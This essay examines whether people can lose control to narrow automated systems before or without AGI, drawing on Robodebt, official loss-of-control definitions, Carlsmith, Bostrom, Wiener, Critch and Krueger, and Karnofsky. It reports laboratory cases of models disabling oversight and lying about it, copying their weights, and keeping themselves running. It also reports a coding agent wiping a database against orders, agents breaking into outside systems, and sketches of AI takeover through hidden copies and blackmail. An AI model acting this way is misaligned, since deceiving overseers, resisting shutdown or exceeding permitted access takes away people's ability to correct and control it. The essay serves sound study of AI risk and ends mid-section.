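# Losing human control to automated systems before or without artificial general intelligence

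## What it means to lose control, and what general intelligence adds

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an automated system that affects them. Many arguments tie this danger to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. In these arguments, people keep control until AGI arrives and may lose it afterwards. Other writers think people can lose control earlier, to systems with much narrower abilities, or gradually, without losing it to any single system.

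A less capable automated system can be harder to stop than a more capable one. From 2015 Australia's Robodebt scheme, which relied on a formula that divided yearly income by twenty-six, charged welfare recipients with debts that many of them did not owe. The people it pursued could not get it stopped for years. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could write software, translate, and hold a conversation on almost any subject. When an update in April 2025 made the model flatter its users, OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

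### Control as three abilities

People control a system when they can see what it does, overrule it, and withdraw it without unacceptable consequences. They can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. A bank officer may see that a scoring program has misjudged an applicant but lack the authority to change the score. A hospital manager may correct an automated staff rota every day but be unable to stop using the software because nobody on the ward remembers how to build a rota by hand.

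The hospital has lost its fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills and procedures it would need to do the work if someone switched the system off. As fallback capacity shrinks, switching the system off does more harm, even though the switch still works just as well. Electricity is the extreme case. Power stations can be shut down, but a society that tried to give up electricity would probably suffer catastrophic loss of life.

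A person can also be assigned to overrule a system without being able to do so. Organisations often promise a "human in the loop", a person who must approve, or may overrule, an automated decision. The term doesn't specify whether that person has the time, information and authority to disagree.

Control can also be held at different levels, by the operator who works with the system, the organisation that owns it, the public, or humanity as a whole. A lender that owns a credit-scoring program can read its rules, reverse its decisions and retire it. A rejected applicant can do none of these things, and neither can the public unless courts, regulators, auditors, journalists or voters can force the lender to make changes. Otherwise, the program is under its owner's control but not the public's, even though it has not malfunctioned. From here on, loss of control means that people at a stated level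 can no longer see, overrule or withdraw a system, whether briefly or permanently.

This test is narrower than one recent alternative. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, whoever is in control must be able to:

- choose goals and revise them;
- run a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
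- muster enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- keep the goals of the various parts of the enterprise in rough agreement.

People can therefore lose control without any machine gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, and that such losses have been possible for a long time.

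They are surely right about that, but partly because their definition is so broad. If control means getting what one sets out to get, a drought or a recession takes it away too. A stricter test is whether particular people can see, overrule and withdraw a particular system. A narrow system is less likely to fail that test, so a failure is more informative. Chin and colleagues also insist that a claim about control is incomplete until it names who has control and at what level, and this still applies under the stricter test. In one of their examples, Air Canada's chatbot issued discounts against company policy. The airline lost some control over its own system, but it is hard to see how the customers lost any.

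### What the official definitions assume

Governments and their advisers mostly use a much stricter definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, is the nearest thing to an official scientific assessment. It describes loss-of-control scenarios as ones in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Its glossary has a slightly different condition, "no clear path to regaining control". If there is a clear way to regain control but it would do great damage, such as shutting down data centres on which hospitals depend, the situation meets the first condition but not the second. The difference matters in practice because *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on the distinction between costly and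 impossible.

Both wordings require general-purpose AI, which means AI that can perform a variety of tasks. This is a weaker condition than AGI, since the system need not match people at those tasks. The experts even count AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structure of biological molecules, because scientists can adapt such models to other uses. A benefits formula or a trading algorithm does not meet the definition, however much damage it does. The words "anyone's control" also mean that humanity as a whole must lose control, so the definition does not apply while even one ministry or company can shut the system down.

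The same experts set aside a second form, passive loss of control, in which wide adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely too much on AI for decisions and other important functions. Passive loss does not require a machine that resists people, and its definition does not require human-level ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers it only in part, under the heading of human autonomy.

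A graded approach comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study better known as the Loss of Control Playbook, went through 130 works on the risks of advanced AI. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then sorted outcomes by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), which gave three grades:

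- **Deviation** is limited harm that people can contain easily, below a threshold of about $1.4 billion that the researchers adapted from a United States government risk assessment. Their examples include a coding system that wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** is great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
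- **Strict loss of control** is maximal and permanent damage, such as human extinction. The other four belong here.

Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control, because the literature reserves the term for something bigger. The grades are useful, but the measurement behind them is weak. The researchers used a single damage estimate for both severity and persistence, so the two necessarily rise together across their scenarios. Such a scale cannot represent a loss that is permanent but does little economic damage. If citizens could never again find out how an agency reaches its decisions, the loss of control might be complete even though the economic damage was slight. The study also excludes human disempowerment, which it considers too uncertain for its method, and this removes most of the slower routes to loss of control.

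The definitions that Stix and colleagues collected differ in whether they can include narrow systems. The research institute RAND and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, both specify general-purpose AI. The European Union's Code of Practice also applies only to general-purpose models, although its description of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" could also fit narrow ones. The code's list of possible causes, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), includes deception, self-replication and resistance to changes of goal, none of which an averaging formula is capable of. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader, covering any AI system that, among other things, departs from the rules its designers or operators set. The Playbook's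 three grades could in principle apply to narrow systems, since they measure damage and duration, though the study focuses on highly advanced future AI.

The dispute over whether loss of control requires general intelligence is partly about definitions. Anyone who starts from the international definition has ruled out narrow systems before examining any cases. The question is substantive only if one asks who can still observe, overrule and withdraw a system, without assuming how the system is designed.

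### Narrow, general and transformative

A narrow system, such as a chess engine, trading program or benefits formula, makes decisions within one domain, whether it follows fixed rules or learns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets a somewhat lower threshold, defining AGI as AI that does most cognitive work as well as people, including most economically valuable remote work. It also excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars from its research agenda.

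Transformative AI is a different kind of term, because it describes effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. To make this less vague he listed three kinds of system, any one of which would probably qualify:

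- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
- AI that could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages (as of 2016);
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its core, if it became the main driver of such a transition.

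Karnofsky wanted a term that did not depend on AI resembling human minds. He argued that AI might transform the world by outperforming humans in a relatively small number of domains. Surveillance and weapons are the clearest ways narrow systems could do this, though he added that whether a leap in surveillance would count as transformative depends on how it played out. Narrow systems might also do it through science, if progress in one crucial field were enough. AI that could do most of the world's jobs would be close to AGI, unless the work were divided among many separate narrow systems.

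In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) thought a single threshold for transformative AI was too coarse and proposed three levels. All three involve change they call practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources it has. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

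| Level | What changes | Historical comparison | Could narrow systems reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Yes, perhaps with existing techniques, through surveillance or drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Possibly, through automated decision-making across many sectors |
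| Radically transformative | The basic measures of human progress and well-being, or trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Only if many separate services together did most economically relevant work |

"Transformative" here has Karnofsky's meaning, which corresponds to the top level. The case that narrow systems could be enough is strong at the lowest level and weaker above it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone named two candidate technologies for the middle level: large language models and a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that learns from existing data. Language models have since become the most general AI systems in existence. This route to broad change has so far involved greater generality, which is some evidence against narrow tools producing such change alone. At the top level, a collection of services that replaces most workers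 without any one of them being a general intelligence is a coherent but untested possibility.

Transformation is also different from loss of control. Electricity changed nearly everything, irreversibly, but people still run the power stations. Some concepts deliberately combine the two. "Prepotent AI", for example, would change the world at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop it.

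### How general AI is now, and what generality adds

As of December 2026, AI models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their abilities remain uneven across kinds of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "jagged" and lists weaknesses in counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from basic errors in long workflows. Its evidence predates December 2025, so some of these examples may be out of date. Today's best models come closer to the Singapore standard of "most" cognitive work than to the international standard of "almost all". Generality is a matter of degree, and people may never agree on the day AGI arrives.

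People can lose control of a narrow system because officials do not listen, staff have lost a skill, or nobody can afford to break a contract. A more general system might also work against human control. It could deceive people so that they don't see what it does, use persuasion or evade monitoring so that they don't overrule it, and copy itself to other machines so that they can't withdraw it.

Researchers have seen parts of this in laboratories. Models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. In at least one study, a model copied files to new servers after researchers presented them as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make a model work). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems it reviewed could not combine such abilities over long periods in the real world. By July 2026,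 Casper and colleagues were more worried. They called behaviour that undermines control a major practical challenge for safety testing, and pointed to agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. They still considered the laboratory results early evidence about individual abilities, well short of proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

Withdrawal can fail without any of this. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, however docile the model.

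The table below compares cases by generality and control, and simplifies both. "Present" means broad ability across many kinds of work, and each loss of control applies only at the level named.

| | Control kept | Control lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Generality absent** | A chess program that its owner can inspect, ignore or delete | Robodebt: the public could not get a simple formula stopped for years, while the government that ran it still could |
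| **Generality present** | GPT-4o in April 2025: OpenAI noticed the fault and withdrew the update within days | Imagined: an AI agent copies itself across rented servers, pays for them from its own earnings, and leaves nobody, at any level, able to find and stop every copy |

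## The view that only general intelligence can take control from people

For many writers on AI risk, losing control means something like an agent copying itself across rented servers until nobody can stop every copy. A benefits formula can ruin lives, but on their view someone always has the authority to switch it off, and eventually somebody does. They think only a machine that can work against its overseers could permanently escape everyone's control. Their claim is about permanent losses at the highest level of control, that of humanity as a whole.

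People who hold this view rarely argue that less capable systems can't take control. They write about what a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would do, and mention lesser systems mostly in passing. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*, that current and foreseeable systems "pose no threat to humanity at large". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for a worldwide halt to large-scale development of general AI, possibly with an exception for narrow systems like AlphaFold. The best source for an argument that people can contain lesser systems is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a study for Open Philanthropy.

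### From Turing to Yudkowsky and Soares

In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought the human species would feel humbled even then (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Elsewhere that year he was less hopeful, predicting that machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments).

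The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this mechanism the intelligence explosion. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, starts from the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He wrote that the first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage. Good's condition tied control to a threshold of intelligence, beyond which people would have to ask the machine how to control it.

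In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so nobody should count on an intelligent machine being docile. A brilliant machine could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, whatever the ends are.

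Ord argues that humanity, unlike chimpanzees, controls its own future because of its mental abilities. If people built an AGI that surpassed them in almost every domain, they would give up the position that now protects them. Carlsmith considers this comparison suggestive but far from airtight. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. People can also shape much about the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

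Yudkowsky and Soares have the least doubt. In their online *Resources for Chapter 6*, which accompany a chapter titled "We'd Lose", they call trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AI "a dicey affair". Some people who disagree with them about nearly everything else agree on this point. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, surveyed published statements by experts and found that almost all who think superintelligence is feasible soon also think people could not control it without first solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its operators intend. The optimists among them, including heads of leading AI companies, expect a solution in time.

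The view affects what people work on. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe a common belief that everything depends on alignment, because humanity permanently loses power if it fails and AI solves the remaining problems if it succeeds. They reject this partly because some of those problems will arrive before any aligned superintelligence does.

### Why a narrow system should lose

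Put in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. When people find that a system is doing harm, they patch it, work around it or switch it off. If one remedy fails, they try another.
2. The harm can last only if something keeps defeating these remedies.
3. A narrow system cannot defeat them, because they come from outside its domain. It can neither foresee them nor act against them.
4. A system that pursues objectives, and whose picture of the world includes its overseers, can foresee the remedies. It will usually have a reason to defeat them as well.
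5. A lasting loss of control therefore requires a system that models its overseers and plans across domains.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the fourth step by comparing humanity to a person playing chess against the program Stockfish. The person will lose, though nobody can predict the exact moves, and they argue that humanity would lose in the same way to a system that was more competent in general. The words "in general" are important because Stockfish illustrates the third step equally well. It beats every human at chess but cannot stop someone from closing the laptop it runs on, because its model of the game doesn't include the laptop.

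Carlsmith distinguishes passive damage from active opposition. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to stop the people cleaning it up. In a footnote, he allows that pathogens and computer viruses come closer to active opposition, but says they too lack the relevant agency and intelligence. An AI system that does not seek power may do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it will not resist when people try to take that power away.

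Bostrom's explanation of why a more capable system would resist being corrected does not assume a survival instinct. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still running later, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. It will also do more for the goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing the goal. The agent therefore has reasons to resist two of the three remedies in the first step, switching off and patching. These reasons apply whatever the goal is, and a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise them.

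An AI can also resist its makers' control without appearing to, so its acceptance of shutdown does not show that it shares their aims. Bostrom notes in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), that a program may be indifferent to its own deletion if it expects its makers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers who examine the failure trust the next system more.

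The same excerpt contains a story about how people might misread their success with narrow systems. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators trace both to the AI's errors of judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents fall. Everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Then researchers test a general AI in a closed environment, where it behaves well, because a weak system with bad goals does best by cooperating until it is strong enough to win. Bostrom calls the end of that cooperation the treacherous turn.

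In his story, the record of fixing narrow systems gives people false confidence about general ones. The story depends on narrow systems being fixable, but he does not argue that they are. He writes that "we may suppose" this automation mostly has the effects people wanted, and in the story the investigations, public debate and better engineering all happen when needed.

### How much generality the argument needs

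Carlsmith describes the kind of system that could permanently take power from people by three conditions.

- *Advanced capability.* The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military or political strategy, and persuasion.
- *Agentic planning.* It makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.
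- *Strategic awareness.* That model is broad and accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Roughly, the system could work out what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off about as well as a human could, and would use the answer in its plans.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, meets the second condition because it plans its moves with a model of the game. It fails the third because that model covers only the board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars also fail the third condition. A thermostat fails the second because it does not plan. To count as an agentic planner, a language model must choose a plan as a means to some objective of its own, so writing an excellent business plan on request is not enough.

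Carlsmith says the first condition does not require AGI or superintelligence. A system that meets it could outclass everyone at hacking and persuasion but be mediocre at most other things. Amadori and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as expecting AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence. The system could also consist of many smaller systems, none of which plans by itself. It need not keep learning after release or have goals of its own between assignments.

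The third condition does require some generality, because a system must know about much more than one domain to represent its overseers, their options and its own power supply. But AGI requires performing well across many domains, not only understanding them, and a system could fall far short of that and still know what an off switch is for. The argument from resistance therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that taking control from people who resist requires a strategic agent, and AGI is one form such an agent might take.

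It is hard to say how much weaker. Carlsmith deliberately set the conditions low, so some systems that meet them might pose little threat. Ord sketches a path to takeover in which an AI hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more machines, steals money, and pays or blackmails people to act for it. He adds that human criminals have already done all of these things over the internet. This makes the early part of his path look less dependent on superhuman ability than the rest of his case suggests, although no gang that can do these things has come close to ruling the world. The boundary between narrow and general systems is also blurred, because a system could start out narrow and become broader before it took control of anything. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of an AI that uses strong skills in AI research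 to build social skills it lacked.

In 2021 Carlsmith judged that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both, but that judgement is now out of date. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. These incidents show that agents short of full AGI can act outside limits their developers believed were in place. However, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes reckless pursuit of a task and no attempt at concealment, so the evidence for deliberate resistance to overseers still comes from other sources.

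Even a system that met all three conditions might lose. One of Carlsmith's premises is that AI will seek power in ways that do great damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth. A separate premise is that this behaviour will grow until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered. People could still step in between the two. He put the probability that the whole chain would happen and end in existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and raised it to more than 10 per cent in 2022. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares also treats whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as an open question. A reviewer in The Spectator argues that a machine that still had to trick or bribe people would be showing its weakness, because they could still switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it might copy itself everywhere before they did.

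### Will anyone oppose it?

People who are determined to stop a narrow system, and have the means, will probably succeed. But the first step of the argument is that people who find a harmful system try to stop it, and nothing in the later steps supports this. For it to be true, somebody must notice the harm, want to end it, have the authority to do so, and be able to manage without the system.

Carlsmith's wording shows how much depends on the assumption. Where a system does not seek power, he finds it "much harder to see why" people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale. Those are close to the three abilities that make up control, so he is in effect saying that people keep them unless an adversary takes them away. But the hospital that could no longer do without its rota software lost one of them without an adversary.

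He could reasonably reply that as harm grows, more people want it to stop, and they can keep trying to stop a system that does not fight back. A bad formula may survive the first few complaints, but it is hard to imagine it surviving once a whole society understands what it does. This reply is weaker when the harm is slow, scattered or hard to see, when it falls on people with little influence, or when the people who could turn the system off profit from running it. Competition can also discourage a firm from giving up a harmful system that its rivals keep.

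The view also has an internal problem. Amadori and colleagues list reliance among the ways a superintelligence might escape control: people build the system so deeply into infrastructure that they become hesitant or unable to shut it down. This scenario doesn't require superior planning. People leave the system on because turning it off would be too disruptive, and they might do the same with a far less capable one. A defender could answer that a superintelligence would make itself indispensable on purpose, which is another route on the same list and does take strategy. That is true, but people can also become dependent on a system that never planned it. Or the defender could say that only an extraordinarily capable system would tempt people to hand over so much, but this is a guess about how people behave.

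Public debate mostly ignores the question. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and causes, but seldom about present facts. In a comparison of the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, one source of disagreement was whether people can recover from failures. LeCun argued that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, while Yampolskiy argued that an existential failure allows no second chance. In the premises that Koçak and colleagues list, both men argue about whether a defence would work, and neither considers that people might not mount one.

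The view assumes that people will stop a narrow system once they know it is doing harm. One can check this assumption against past cases, because narrow systems have already done harm that somebody could have stopped. Prompt correction once the harm became known would support the assumption. The assumption would be weaker if people who knew of the harm and had the authority to end it left the system running, or tried to end it and found that they no longer had the staff to do the work. Even many such failures would not refute the view for humanity as a whole, unless local losses of control can spread or add up.

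## The view that narrower abilities are enough

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that a machine can escape human control without being cleverer than anyone. It only has to act faster than people can follow, with a purpose slightly different from the one they intended. People who are willing to stop it may then learn of the harm too late.

### Wiener's bottle factory

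Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He disputed the popular belief that people can always interfere with a machine they built because nothing comes out of it that they did not put in. He allowed that people can probably understand any machine eventually, but argued that it may finish its task long before they do, when their criticism is too late to be useful. He thought this can happen even with machines that "do not in any way transcend man's intelligence".

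One of Wiener's examples was a checkers program that learned from past games. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could beat its programmer, and Wiener concluded that the programmer no longer had fully effective control over it. That conclusion is too strong if control includes the ability to withdraw a system, since the programmer could have switched the program off without losing anything important.

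Wiener is more convincing on why an off switch may not help. To steer anything, people need information about what it is doing. Patients with locomotor ataxia have healthy muscles but cannot stand, because they can no longer sense where their legs are. Similarly, an operator with a working switch cannot use it in time if the machine runs too fast for anyone to see that it should be stopped. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener adds that if the boy had searched his master's books for the charm to stop it, he might have drowned before finding it.

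Speed is harmful only when the machine doesn't do what people want, as in Wiener's example of a bottle factory. A program that runs the factory for maximum productivity could bankrupt the owner with unsaleable bottles "before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier". The program follows its instructions exactly, but the instructions don't take into account whether anyone will buy the bottles. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In one story, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

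The factory is an odd example of speed, because six months is plenty of time to stop a production line and anyone who looked in the warehouse would have seen the problem. The owner loses control because the information doesn't reach him. The damage is also limited, because production eventually stops once the factory is bankrupt.

Wiener also expected that people might use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They would have to train these machines on war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real nuclear wars to learn from. If the scoring of the games differed from what the country actually wanted, a machine might make decisions that won by that scoring but destroyed the country.

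Wiener's example shows a gap in the argument that only a strategic opponent can take control permanently. The argument depends on the assumption that harm lasts only while something keeps defeating people's attempts to end it. A machine that does irreversible damage in a single action doesn't have to defeat any attempts to undo the harm. Such a machine can be quite narrow, although people must first connect it to the weapons, and they could choose not to.

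### Prepotent AI

Sixty years later, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, quoted Wiener's warning and asked what abilities AI would need before humanity could no longer stop it. Most of the report proposes technical research, but it opens with an argument that AI could endanger human survival without reaching human-level or fully general intelligence. They argued only that this was conceivable, and they considered the AI systems of 2020 too limited to pose such a risk.

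Their central concept is prepotence. An AI technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth in a way that satisfies two clauses:

- **Impact.** The transformation is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- **Unstoppability.** No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them suddenly agreed that they should. Changing the form it takes does not count as stopping it.

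The impact clause corresponds roughly to transformative AI, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that people cannot stop. The unstoppability clause is very demanding because it excludes failures that people could stop but don't, however large they grow. Robodebt, for example, lasted for years because the people who could end it did not. The clause also ignores the harm that stopping a technology would cause. Read literally, it excludes a technology that humanity could switch off only by letting billions of people starve.

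Critch and Krueger chose not to start from superintelligence, which by Bostrom's definition requires outstanding ability in nearly every field, from science to social skills. They thought an AI could be dangerous with only some of these abilities. They also thought Bostrom's reasons for expecting a superintelligence to be unstoppable assumed something like a rational agent pursuing goals, and they wanted an account without that assumption. Their definition of an AI system covers any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate.

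They distinguish three deployment events, which leave people with less and less room to act.

| Deployment event | What follows | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes transformative | A very large change to the human habitat | Perhaps stop or reverse the change |
| AI becomes prepotent | A change that nobody can stop or reverse | Perhaps channel it in a better direction |
| AI becomes unsurvivable, which they call "misaligned prepotent AI" | Conditions in which the human species cannot live | Nothing that would prevent extinction |

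The events can coincide, but they cannot happen in a different order, because every unsurvivable technology is also prepotent and every prepotent one is also transformative. A technology may have the relevant property when people deploy it or acquire it later. Critch and Krueger imagine one group running an AI system that manages machine-learning development but lacks a key ability. Another group then publishes an open-source algorithm, which the system learns about and uses to fill the gap. Neither group has built a prepotent AI by itself, and perhaps neither notices that one now exists. Human weakness could also bring about one of these events. For example, a system could become unsurvivable without changing if a war destroyed people's capacity to cope with it.

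Critch and Krueger expect a prepotent technology to be unsurvivable unless people take great care to make it safe. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, food, and a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation, while machines already operate under the ocean and on Mars. If a technology keeps changing the whole Earth and nobody can stop it, it may eventually remove something that humans need. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet, which would most likely be deadly. But developers don't choose technologies at random. They mostly build for customers who need these same conditions to survive, and Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how much effort people put into safety. Their argument is a good reason not to take survival for granted, but it doesn't show how likely survival is.

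### Three abilities that might be enough

Critch and Krueger name three kinds of ability that might make an AI technology prepotent.

- *Technological autonomy.* The AI outperforms the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at original research and engineering. It might build prepotent systems, or it might expand its own activities until people could no more contend with them than other animals can contend with human industry.
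- *Replication speed.* The AI copies itself and consumes the Earth's physical resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene.
- *Social acumen.* The AI manipulates nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

Carlsmith's list of powerful abilities also includes scientific research and persuasion. He thought these would threaten humanity only in a system that also makes plans and understands what it could gain from power over people. Critch and Krueger require neither planning nor this understanding. They could be right about replication even if Carlsmith is right about research and persuasion, so each ability needs a separate argument.

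### A virus against a society

Critch and Krueger use an analogy to argue that fast replication could be enough. A virus can kill a large animal as a side effect of taking its cells apart to make copies of itself. The virus isn't more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. It only has to overwhelm or evade the immune system, which they call "a domain-specific problem".

The analogy disproves the general claim that the more intelligent side always wins. It is less convincing about humanity, because a society can respond in more ways than an immune system can. Immune systems learn, but each one learns inside a single body and has a limited set of responses. People can study a virus, isolate the sick, close borders, develop a vaccine and warn the uninfected. Smallpox plagued humanity for many centuries until vaccination campaigns eradicated it in the 1970s. People facing a replicating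 machine could also cut the power, disconnect networks or bomb the factories.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that AI can be inadequately controlled without surpassing people in every cognitive domain. More limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. But the paper sets a much higher standard for claims about extinction, because human populations live in many places and in different circumstances, and some could adapt after a severe disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. The virus analogy explains only how intervention might fail, since the death of one animal is very different from the end of a species.

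The analogy leaves out an advantage that viruses have, which is that they evolve. Influenza changes so quickly that manufacturers have to keep updating the vaccine, although no virus foresees a vaccine or plans a way around it. Random variation produces many versions, and the ones that the vaccine misses spread. Something that has no understanding of its opponents can therefore keep defeating their remedies, which is impossible for a narrow system according to the argument for strategic agents. A replicating machine could do the same if its copies varied, though engineers could try to make copying exact.

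A society's ability to learn helps less when a threat grows faster, as Wiener would have expected. Suppose a program doubles its number of copies at a steady rate, and nobody notices until there are about a million. That takes 20 doublings, and 10 more will produce a billion copies. People have ten months to respond if each doubling takes a month, but only ten hours if it takes an hour, when only a response prepared in advance would be of much use.

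Copying is also harder for machines than for viruses, which get nearly everything they need from a living cell. A machine that copied itself from raw materials would have to mine and refine them, manufacture parts and generate power, work that now takes whole industries. Software spreads much more easily, but it runs on computers that people own, power and repair. Software that could only copy itself might do enormous damage, but it would not consume the Earth's physical resources in the way Critch and Krueger describe.

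### Karnofsky's PASTA

Technological autonomy is closely related to an idea from Karnofsky, who had introduced the term "transformative AI". His 2021 *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* describes a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA, which is any AI system or group of systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky wanted to avoid some of the "unnecessary baggage" of the debate over AGI, and he wrote that something narrower than AGI would be "plenty" to make this the most important century in history.

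He expected PASTA to emerge piece by piece, probably without a single deliberate project. Developers might train some AIs to write papers and others to design or criticise blueprints and manufacturing processes. They could then train "manager" AIs to divide up the work, and "judge" AIs to check papers for errors and originality. Each kind of system might earn its own revenue, and developers might improve each for different reasons. Eventually, some combination of these systems could do everything in science and technology that had once required a person.

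The consequences come from a feedback loop in which new ideas allow people to build more and better AI systems, and those systems produce more new ideas. Karnofsky thought that today's computers could not complete this loop because innovation still depended on humans, whose numbers grow slowly. PASTA would remove that limit if it were as good as people at making more PASTA, so he did not need to assume that it was smarter than them.

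Karnofsky's definition of PASTA does not state how large the speed-up must be. If machines took over the last human tasks over several decades, science might continue at a familiar pace. Even very fast science would satisfy only the impact clause of prepotence. To explain how people could lose control, Karnofsky adds that PASTA systems might develop objectives of their own and try to fool or defeat people. This is the argument from strategic resistance again. He also mentions that PASTA could invent devastating weapons for people to use. Such weapons could do irreversible damage, as in Wiener's nuclear example, even if the AI had no aims against humanity.

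### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic now publishes figures on how much of its own research AI does. These figures are the closest available test of PASTA, because the feedback loop would probably start in AI research.

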